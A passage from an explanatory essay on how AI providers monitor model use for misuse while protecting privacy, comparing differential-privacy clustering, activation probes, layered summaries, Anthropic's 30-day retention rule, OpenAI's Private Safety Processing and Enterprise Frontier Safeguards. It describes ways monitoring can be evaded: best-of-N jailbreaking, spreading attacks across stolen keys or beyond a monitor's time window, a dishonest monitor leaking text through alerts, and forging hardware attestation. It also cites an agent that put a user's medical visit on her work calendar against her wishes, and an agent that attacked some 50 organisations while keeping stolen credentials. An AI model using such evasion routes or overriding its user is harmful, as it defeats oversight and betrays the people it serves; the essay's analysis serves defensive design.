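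In *Urania* (2025), Liu, Cohen and colleagues present a system like Clio that has this guarantee. Urania adds random noise when it forms groups and when it counts their members, and it skips groups whose noisy count is too low. A model then picks up to five keywords for each sampled conversation from a fixed list. Urania adds noise to the keyword counts, and a model writes the group's description using only the most common keywords. The guarantee therefore does not depend on a model removing every private detail. Google researchers who used Urania stress this point in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026).

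The noise makes the results much less detailed. Liu and colleagues measured how many of the topics found by a simplified, non-private version of Clio also appeared in Urania's output. The total ε below is the sum of the values for each step.

| Total ε | Share of topics that Urania also found |
|---|---|
| No limit (no noise) | 91% |
| 17 | 72% |
| 14 | 46% |
| 8 | 27% |
| 5 | 8% |

The number of groups fell from about 3,700 at the weakest privacy setting to 300 at the strongest. An AI judge preferred Urania's descriptions to the non-private ones in 62 to 70 per cent of comparisons, but when it scored the descriptions separately, both kinds averaged below 1.4 out of 5.

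Newer methods lose less information. *SHIP* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) starts from the questions analysts want to ask and publishes an artificial table with statistics similar to those of the real data. On factual questions about a public collection of chats, this method was on average 12.7 percentage points more accurate than the best earlier private method. It still struggled with questions about long conversations that keep changing topic.

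Urania's guarantee covers each conversation separately. For someone with 75 conversations, the median in Zaman and Hoque's study, an ε of 5 per conversation could add up to as much as 375 over the whole history, which guarantees nothing in practice.

For oversight, there is a deeper problem. Suppose an analyst wants to tell from the published results whether one particular harmful conversation took place. If E is the set of results that would make the analyst raise an alarm, the definition limits recall:

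recall ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ

Under differential privacy, with a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, recall can't exceed about 0.3 per cent at an ε of 1 or about 15 per cent at an ε of 5. Better engineering won't raise these limits, because differential privacy is meant to hide individual conversations. Differentially private reports can show that a kind of fraud is spreading across thousands of conversations, but a provider needs another method to find a lone attacker.

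### Risk scores and layered summaries

A provider looking for individual offenders can keep a risk score for each session. Tamkin and colleagues had a model rate how concerning 200 conversations were on a scale from 1 to 5. The model's ranking closely matched that of human reviewers, with a correlation of 0.84 (1 would be perfect agreement). A score on this scale contains at most 2.3 bits of information, much less than a sentence, but even one label can be sensitive.

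Scoring each session separately can miss a pattern across sessions. Someone who has an agent click a button on a website may be testing the site or running a click farm, which cheats advertisers with fake clicks. Each session would probably get a low score either way.

For this reason, Anthropic also uses layered summaries. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. A model first reduces each interaction, which may run to hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and screenshots, to a few hundred tokens covering the user's aim and what happened. In another call, a model reads hundreds of these summaries, usually from one user, and reports the overall pattern, a category of harm and links to representative interactions. A reviewer who finds the report worrying opens the linked interactions and a random sample of others.

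When staff compared the first-stage summaries with the originals, they judged 96 per cent accurate enough and 98 per cent complete enough. They found the reports on each user as a whole harder to measure. The method also flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, although its instructions had not mentioned them.

Layered summaries reduce how much people read more than how much the company stores, because the links to the original text are useful only while that text exists. Anthropic applies the same access rules to the summaries as to the originals, which is sensible because a summary of a few hundred tokens can easily include someone's medical diagnosis.

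### Classifiers that read internal activity

The filter Anthropic runs before its text classifiers is a probe, a small program that turns a model's activations (the numbers the model computes as it works) into a risk score. According to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), earlier research found that probes often detect harm sooner and with less computation than text classifiers.

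*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026), from the AI company Reflection AI, reports unusually good results for a probe used alone. The probe was trained on more than a million labelled passages from agent sessions. It scores every token, so its score can rise during a harmful request and fall again if the model refuses.

| Measure | Result |
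|---|---|
| Harmful passages caught by the probe | 93.1% |
| Harmful passages caught by a language model reading the text | 72.7% |
| Attacks that succeeded without the probe | 8.27% |
| Attacks that succeeded if the probe's flags had blocked them | 0.56% |
| Slowdown with 64 users at once and an extra chip for the probe | 0.6% |

The researchers had set the probe to flag up to 5 per cent of harmless sessions. These sessions were deliberately difficult, so the rate on ordinary traffic should be lower. A provider with millions of users would still need to know that rate. An AI model also labelled which sessions were harmful, so the probe may share that model's mistakes.

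A company could keep only the probe's highest score for each session and where it occurred. This record would be very small, but the probe would still process as much of the conversation as a text classifier does, because the model computes the activations from all of it. If the company later wanted to apply a better probe to old sessions, it would need the text or the activations, which take up far more space. It would also need control of the model, because a business that uses a model through another company's servers normally never receives the activations.

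### The trade-off in bits

All these designs try to solve the same problem. Let X be the transcript, Y whether it involves harm, S a private fact about the user, and T the derived record that the company keeps. Mutual information, the measure Anwar and colleagues applied to written reasoning, gives the number of bits that T reveals about each. The company wants a high I(Y;T) and a low I(S;T), so it could choose T to maximise:

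I(Y;T) − λ × I(S;T)

The number λ is how many bits about harm the company would give up to avoid exposing one bit about the private fact. I(Y;T) can't exceed I(Y;X), because processing a transcript can't add information about harm.

If harm and the private fact are unrelated, the company can record only whether the session was harmful. But the two are often related. Suppose that in 100 sessions, people ask about prescriptions for strong painkillers. Half of them are forging a prescription and half are addicted, and the transcripts reveal both facts.

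| | Addicted | Not addicted |
|---|---|---|
| Forging a prescription | 40 | 10 |
| Not forging | 10 | 40 |

A log that labels every forger correctly also reveals that each one has an 80 per cent chance of being addicted. This exposes 0.28 bits about addiction, and no record that identifies every forger can expose less. To expose nothing, the company has to use labels that are equally common among addicted and non-addicted users. The best it can do is this:

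| Label | Addicted forgers | Other forgers | Addicted, not forging | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forging | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Not forging | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Unclear | 30 | 0 | 0 | 30 |

Half the people under each label are addicted, so knowing someone's label doesn't help anyone guess whether that person is addicted. But 30 of the 50 forgers are now among the unclear cases.

| Record | I(Y;T), harm | I(S;T), addiction |
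|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | 1.00 bits | 1.00 bits |
| Correct label for every forger | 1.00 bits | 0.28 bits |
| Balanced labels | 0.40 bits | 0 bits |
| No record | 0 bits | 0 bits |

The balanced labels are also unfair. To assign them, the company has to work out who is addicted. It then clears all 10 innocent users who are addicted but only 10 of the 40 who are not. A company would probably do better to keep the correct labels and restrict who can see them.

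Mutual information is an average, so I(S;T) can be low even when the log leaks something serious. If a log covers 1,000 users and reveals whether a particular one has an illness but nothing about the others, the average exposure is at most 0.001 bits per user, but that user has lost all privacy on the matter. Differential privacy is stricter because its limit applies to every conversation.

### What a company loses with the text

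A company that keeps only scores can't recheck old conversations when it learns that it was looking for the wrong thing. Tamkin and colleagues found that Anthropic's safety classifiers often failed to flag translations of sexually explicit text. They discovered this by using Clio to score the text of a random sample of conversations for concern, then comparing those scores with the classifiers' verdicts. If Anthropic had kept only the verdicts, its log would have listed the missed conversations as harmless. New kinds of misuse raise the same problem. In July 2026, users copied OpenAI's encrypted reasoning between conversations. They would probably have scored low for malware or weapons, and OpenAI could not have found them by searching old scores.

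A flagged user also needs the text to contest the flag. The same study found that Anthropic's classifiers had wrongly flagged people who wanted help with their CVs, and *Dungeons & Dragons* players who asked about creatures' combat strength. A player could quickly clear up such a mistake by pointing to the chat. But Anthropic's 2025 terms let it keep safety scores for five years longer than flagged text, so the chat may already be deleted when the player contests the score.

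A provider could reduce this problem by giving users digitally signed copies of their chats, so that they could later prove what a deleted conversation contained. Alternatively, customers could keep the text themselves, as in Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026).

Summaries can also make people look worse than they are. Anthropic warns researchers that its tool's group descriptions sometimes "assume the worst", partly because the tool's instructions favour describing harm clearly. For example, a description may call ordinary legal guidance "uncredentialed legal advice". When the tool has to name a problem in every conversation, it will name one even if there is none. An overseer who has only the description can't tell an exaggeration from a real offence.

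A summary can also omit the most important line. In Tamkin and colleagues' review, the most common error was leaving out some of the user's requests when a long conversation covered several topics. A summary can also keep private details it should have removed. When Annamalai and colleagues ran Clio's extraction step on 100 artificial medical chats, 49 of Claude's summaries still revealed the illness. Anthropic's much lower figure of 1.5 per cent came from ordinary conversations, and its auditor counted an illness as private only if the text could also identify the person or a small group.

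In the booking session, the line an overseer needs is also the private one. The summary "The assistant booked a medical appointment" protects the woman's privacy but doesn't show that the agent disobeyed her by putting the visit on her work calendar. A summary that said "The user wanted to hide a medical visit from her employer" would show the disobedience but expose her secret. A company can measure how often its summaries fail in either way by having reviewers compare a sample with the originals, as Anthropic's staff did, but it must do this before deleting the text.

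## Who holds the text and who may open it

A company can recheck a score or summary only against the original text, so someone has to keep that text for a while. In June 2026 Anthropic decided that, for its most capable models, it or its cloud partners would keep the text, even for business customers with zero data retention. By the end of the year, both Anthropic and OpenAI had designs that leave the text with the customer and run software there to read it.

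### Anthropic's 30-day rule

Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* requires prompts and outputs to be stored for 30 days on every platform that offers covered models. The rule took effect on 9 June. As of November, Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists six models. Three are versions of Claude Mythos, which only approved partners can use, and three are versions of Claude Fable, which any commercial customer can use. Each Fable model is a Mythos model with extra safeguards.

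Consumers saw no change, because Anthropic already stored their chats. The rule affected businesses with zero data retention, which had to switch retention on or stay with older models. Their protection already had gaps. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, zero data retention does not cover the company's web console or Claude Managed Agents, a service that runs agents for customers and generally keeps session transcripts until the customer deletes them. A business with a zero-retention contract could therefore still have months of agent transcripts on Anthropic's servers.

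Anthropic has this rule because some attacks can be detected only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping one gets through. A classifier that checks each request in isolation can block the variations it recognises, but it can't detect that the same person has tried 300 times. Anthropic also cites espionage and data extortion, where the individual steps may look like ordinary technical work.

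Best-of-N attacks are a good argument for keeping some record, though not necessarily the full text, because a provider could catch a crude one by counting near-identical fingerprints. Espionage is a better argument for keeping the text, because an overseer has to know what the steps were to see that they fit together.

### The reviewers and the access log

Software reads all the retained text, and people can read some of it. In June, Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* allowed human access only after a flag for "potential serious harm" or a written request from the customer. A small group of approved reviewers could then open the text, using tools that prevented them from copying or downloading it.

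The current wording is looser. Staff can read text only through "a controlled access path", and a flag for potential harm is now just one example of when they might do so. Anthropic has also dropped the sentence about copying and downloading. It may not have changed its practice, but it now promises customers less in writing.

The exceptions to deletion have shifted in a similar way. In June, Anthropic could keep text beyond 30 days if the text was part of a safety investigation or if the law required it. On the current retention page, a flag from an automated system is enough, although the list of covered models still refers to an investigation. Most flags for rare harms are false, so under the looser version Anthropic could keep a harmless customer's text because of a false alarm that nobody investigates, possibly for the two years that its ordinary terms allow for flagged text.

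Anthropic records all human access in a log it describes as tamper-proof, meaning reviewers can't suppress or change the entries. A common way to build such a log is to include in each new entry a hash of the previous one. If someone alters entry 50, its hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 51. Correcting entry 51 changes its hash too, so every later entry must also be rewritten. Someone who controls the whole log could still do this without detection, unless an outsider holds a copy of a recent hash.

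An access log discourages a curious employee from looking up a celebrity's company, but only if somebody reads the log. Anthropic offers "eligible" organisations access transparency logs, which should let them check for themselves who opened their text. Other customers have to trust Anthropic to check its own staff. These logs also cover only the official route, so they would not record a thief who copied the underlying storage.

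### Why businesses objected

Many customers accepted the security argument but still couldn't use the models. Anthropic says that a company in a regulated industry can't easily let another business hold its data. It has to notify its own customers, change contracts, and meet internal rules on storage and audits. Some companies must also follow rules about who may see privileged legal material, drug-safety reports or information that could move share prices. The customers didn't mind a review of flagged text as long as their own staff did it.

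Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reports that Microsoft restricted its internal use of the models. Her claim that storing the data would violate the GDPR is too strong, since the GDPR lets a company store personal data for a stated purpose. Still, a European hospital would have had to justify a new copy of its patients' records to its regulator. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models on secret puzzles, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because Anthropic would have kept the questions, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*.

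In an August risk report, quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, Anthropic predicted that businesses used to zero retention would dislike the rule. It also thought the rule could damage its business if competitors didn't do the same, but called the rule "essential" for catching attacks that span multiple requests.

### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

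OpenAI announced a week later that it would not follow. On 19 August, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns across requests without letting OpenAI's staff read them. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters an example of such a pattern. A user asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, then asks about remote access and what security tools can detect in a later one. Either conversation could be research, but together they may be preparation for an attack.

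The text stays on infrastructure the customer controls. OpenAI is also developing an option to store it on its own servers, encrypted with keys the customer holds. In both versions, automated systems read the text, and the customer receives the full alert. OpenAI receives only the alert's category and severity, which it can use to decide whether to restrict the account. The customer can choose to send OpenAI the relevant text to support an appeal or help with an investigation.

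The customer may not be entirely free to make that choice. If OpenAI suspended a law firm over a severe "cyber" alert triggered by a lawyer's work on a hacking case, the firm could clear up the mistake by sending the conversation. But the conversation is privileged, so the firm would have to either disclose a client's secrets or persuade OpenAI without evidence.

The one exception to zero data retention is that OpenAI keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material so that people can review and report them.

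OpenAI planned to begin the rollout in September and publish a technical white paper at the same time. As of early December, neither a paper nor a rollout notice appears to be public. The last clear update is from August, when OpenAI was testing the system with early customers. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* cites a Bloomberg report that these customers included Microsoft and Databricks.

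### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

On 1 September, Anthropic announced its own system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS). Customers can store the text in their own cloud accounts, with their own encryption keys, access rules and audit logs. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of the text for signs of stolen customer credentials and of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons. Customer storage, customer keys and fully automated review are separate options, so two companies with EFS may have quite different protection. Anthropic doesn't charge for EFS, but customers pay their cloud host for storage and for each read or transfer of the data.

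Until EFS was ready, Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable 5 and 5.1 with zero data retention, and it later extended this to Fable 5.2. The arrangement covers only customers' internal business applications and some products built on Claude, and Anthropic can withdraw it. Classifiers still check each request as it arrives.

This concession is hard to reconcile with the August risk report. Within about three weeks, Anthropic went from calling retention essential to waiving it for some customers, with no replacement in service. The waiver makes it harder to detect a criminal using a key stolen from a bank or hospital, which is one of the dangers Anthropic cites. Anthropic may have judged that these customers are unlikely to attack anyone themselves.

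EFS reached public beta in late November. Pogorelec (2026) describes how it works in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*. When the monitor finds a threat, it creates a "Safety Case" that contains neither prompts nor responses. The customer's security team collects the case and can look up the text in its own storage. On Amazon Bedrock and in Google's managed version, the cloud host runs the monitoring instead of Anthropic, and the data never leaves the host's environment. Support for Microsoft's platform, Foundry, was still to come.

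Whether this counts as zero data retention is debatable. *Claude Fable 5 data retention may move to your cloud, not vanish* (Popular AI, 2026) argued before the launch that it doesn't, because a copy must still exist somewhere. By the usual contract definition it does, since the provider keeps nothing. But a thief who breaks into the customer's cloud account will find a month of conversations that the customer could have chosen not to store under real zero retention.

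### The three designs compared

The EFS column assumes that the customer has turned on all three options.

| | 30-day rule | Private Safety Processing | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the text is | With Anthropic or the cloud host | With the customer, or with OpenAI under the customer's keys | In the customer's cloud account |
| Whose software reads it | Anthropic's | OpenAI's | Anthropic's, or the cloud host's |
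| Which people can read it | Approved reviewers, usually after a flag | The customer's staff | The customer's staff |
| Who can delete it | Anthropic or the host, automatically after 30 days | Probably the customer | The customer, within limits that Anthropic has not made clear |
| What the provider's staff learn from a flag | What the text says | Category and severity | None of the text |
| Status in early December 2026 | In force | Previewed; no public launch found | Public beta |

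Sources differ on how soon an EFS customer may delete its text. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, which appeared before the official announcement, expected the 30-day minimum to stay. The Stack later reported that customers could store the data under their own retention policies. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* says that Anthropic has not disclosed how long a window its monitor analyses. If the window is 14 days and an attacker spaces the steps of a project three weeks apart, the monitor would never analyse two of them together.

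Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, thinks Anthropic and OpenAI were arguing about evidence rather than monitoring itself. In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), he says that Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted the provider to hold the alert and the customer to hold the case. He adds that when the provider stops keeping text, the customer has to do the investigating. A large bank has a security team for this, but a ten-person clinic may have nobody who can tell a real alert from a false one. Anthropic designed EFS largely with the advice of very large companies.

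### If the customer is the attacker

Sending flags to the customer works best when the customer is the victim. If a thief uses a hospital's key to attack other organisations, the hospital will want to know at once, and it knows better than Anthropic which requests its staff made. The same is true when an agent goes beyond what its user wanted.

This arrangement works worst when the attackers run the account. They would receive the alert, learn which of their activities triggered it, and be able to delete the text. OpenAI would still have a category and a severity, which may be enough to close the account. Anthropic has not explained what, if anything, its staff receive from EFS in such a case.

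With only the label "cyber, severe", Anthropic could have banned the group behind the 2025 espionage campaign but would not have known which victims to warn. Zero data retention is available only to approved businesses, so a spy would find it hard to get directly. A group that controlled an approved company, or had an accomplice inside one, could still use it.

A provider that keeps no text could still make evidence harder to hide. Its software would hash each exchange before it goes into the customer's storage, and keep the hash. If the provider had 10,000 hashes and the monitor later found matching text for only 9,700, the other 300 exchanges must have been deleted or changed, and the provider could suspend the account until the customer explained. To stop anyone from identifying short prompts by guessing, the software could add a long random number to each text before hashing it and store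 the number only with the text. The hashes would reveal missing or changed text but couldn't be used to recover it. Neither company has said publicly whether it does anything similar.

### Attacks spread across customers

Suppose an attacker has stolen keys from 20 companies and sends 15 variations of a forbidden prompt through each. Any best-of-N detector with access to all 300 attempts should flag them. But if the text is kept in 20 separate stores and each monitor covers only one, each monitor has just 15 attempts to analyze, and a busy developer testing prompts could easily produce that many.

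Under the 30-day rule, Anthropic can search all the text it holds for the pattern. It says detection requires comparing activity "across time and accounts". OpenAI also wants to catch people who coordinate across accounts, but has not said whether its monitor can connect different customers' accounts. If it can't, OpenAI would still see 20 similar alerts arriving close together, provided that 15 attempts were enough to trigger one.

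Providers could instead compare derived records, such as fingerprints of suspicious prompts. They could also compare metadata such as times and network addresses, which a promise to keep no prompts or outputs doesn't necessarily cover. Willing advises companies to ask whether zero retention extends to metadata, telemetry and safety signals.

Cloud hosting further limits what any one company can see. Amazon and Google operate EFS for the versions of Claude they manage, so an attacker who uses both would leave some of the evidence with each. This was already partly true under the 30-day rule, because retained text from these hosts stays in their environments.

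### What customer-held keys protect against

Encryption scrambles stored text so that only someone with the key can read it. If the customer holds the key, neither a thief who copies the storage nor a provider employee who browses it can read the text. Key-management services usually log each use of a key, which gives the customer its own record of when software decrypted its text.

A monitor, however, normally has to decrypt text before judging it, so the customer must give the provider's software permission to use the key. While that permission lasts, the customer is trusting the software to read the text, return a label and keep no copy. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* stresses that promising employees can't see the text is different from promising the company's systems can't see it. Both companies promise only that employees can't.

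Customer storage also leaves open whether a court could order Anthropic to produce its customers' records. American courts can order a party in a lawsuit to produce records in its "possession, custody, or control". A publisher suing Anthropic could argue that Anthropic's standing access to customers' stores amounts to control. The argument may well fail, especially if only a program has access, but neither company has addressed it. The question wouldn't arise under true zero retention, because there would be no stored records to produce.

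### Secure hardware

Specialised chips can partly solve the problem of trusting the provider's software. They create a protected area in a computer whose memory they encrypt, so that even the machine's operator can't read what is inside. This is called confidential computing, and a monitor could run in it as follows:

1. The provider loads the monitor into the protected area.
2. The chip computes a hash of the software and signs it with a secret key that the manufacturer built in. This is called remote attestation.
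3. The customer's key service checks the signature, and checks that the hash matches a version of the monitor that the customer has approved.
4. Only then does the service release the decryption key, over a connection that ends inside the protected area.
5. The monitor reads the text and sends out an alert or nothing.

If everything works, the customer knows that a particular program on a genuine chip is reading the text, but not whether the program is harmless. To check that, someone has to inspect the code and confirm that it produces that hash. Apple, which has used a similar design since 2024 for AI requests too large for its phones, publishes its server software so that outsiders can examine it. An AI company may be reluctant to do the same with a misuse monitor, because attackers would study it too. An independent auditor could inspect the code in private, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic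 has published an audit of its design.

The alerts themselves could leak text. If there are 32 categories and 4 severity levels, each alert can carry 7 bits of information. A dishonest monitor could spell out about 875 characters in 1,000 false alerts, enough for a password or a diagnosis. Capping the number of alerts would limit how much could leak.

The hardware can also fail. The TEE.fail attack, demonstrated in October 2025, can extract secret keys from a server, including keys that Intel machines use for attestation. It requires physical access and under $1,000 of equipment. With an attestation key, an ordinary computer can pass as a protected one. Most thieves can't get into a data centre, but the operator can, and this hardware is supposed to keep the operator out.

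Updates may be the most awkward problem in practice. Providers change their classifiers often, sometimes within days of a new attack, and each change produces a new hash. Customers who must approve every version may run an outdated monitor for weeks, while those who approve new versions automatically must trust the provider again.

In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, the summary of a conference talk, Sai Deep Tetali, who leads a privacy team at OpenAI, argues that encryption and attestation can give stronger guarantees than policy alone. Tetali lists software updates, appeals, incidents and deciding whom to trust among the unsolved problems of such systems. OpenAI did not mention secure hardware when it announced Private Safety Processing, so it is too early to assume the system uses it.

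### Employees and consumers

In all these schemes the customer is a company, whose interests may differ from those of the person typing. Suppose the woman in the booking session had used an assistant that her employer provides. Under the 30-day rule, Anthropic or a cloud host would hold her referral letter, and a stranger might read it after a flag. Under EFS, the letter would be stored in her employer's cloud account, and her employer's security team would receive the flag. She would probably rather have a stranger read the letter than her employer, since she had asked the assistant to keep the visit off her work calendar.

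Her employer could have logged the conversation anyway, but many companies choose not to. A scheme that requires companies to store conversations gives them a record they may not have wanted and can later search for other purposes. They could limit such searches by letting staff open only the conversations that triggered an alert and by logging each access, as Anthropic does with its own reviewers. EFS lets a customer set such rules but does not appear to require them.

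People who use a chatbot on their own account get none of this protection. OpenAI's new system doesn't cover its Free, Plus, Go or Pro plans, according to Axios, and Anthropic's consumer plans also stay under ordinary terms. In *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses*, Ferreira (2026) covers a report that OpenAI hired hundreds of contractors to review ChatGPT logs by hand, to improve the answers rather than to find misuse. Businesses got the strongest limits on human reading because they could refuse to buy the models, while people's private questions about their health or marriages have weaker limits.

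### No published detection results

Neither company appears to have published how much misuse its system detects. For the 30-day rule, the missing figure is the number of attacks Anthropic caught only because it had kept text. For the two newer systems, nobody outside the companies knows the recall or false-positive rate, or how they compare with checking requests one at a time.

There is indirect evidence that looking across requests helps, including Brown and colleagues' results on split-up biology questions. Pogorelec also cites an operation from Anthropic's September threat report in which an agent attacked about 50 organisations, delegated tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions. The operation shows that such attacks happen, but not that keeping everyone's text for a month exposes them. Anthropic has not explained why it chose 30 days over 7 or 90.

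Anthropic probably has the data to find out. For every confirmed case since June, it could report whether the first flag came from a single request or from several together, and how many days separated the earliest and latest of those requests. If the requests fell within a week in nearly all cases, customers could delete the other three weeks of text.
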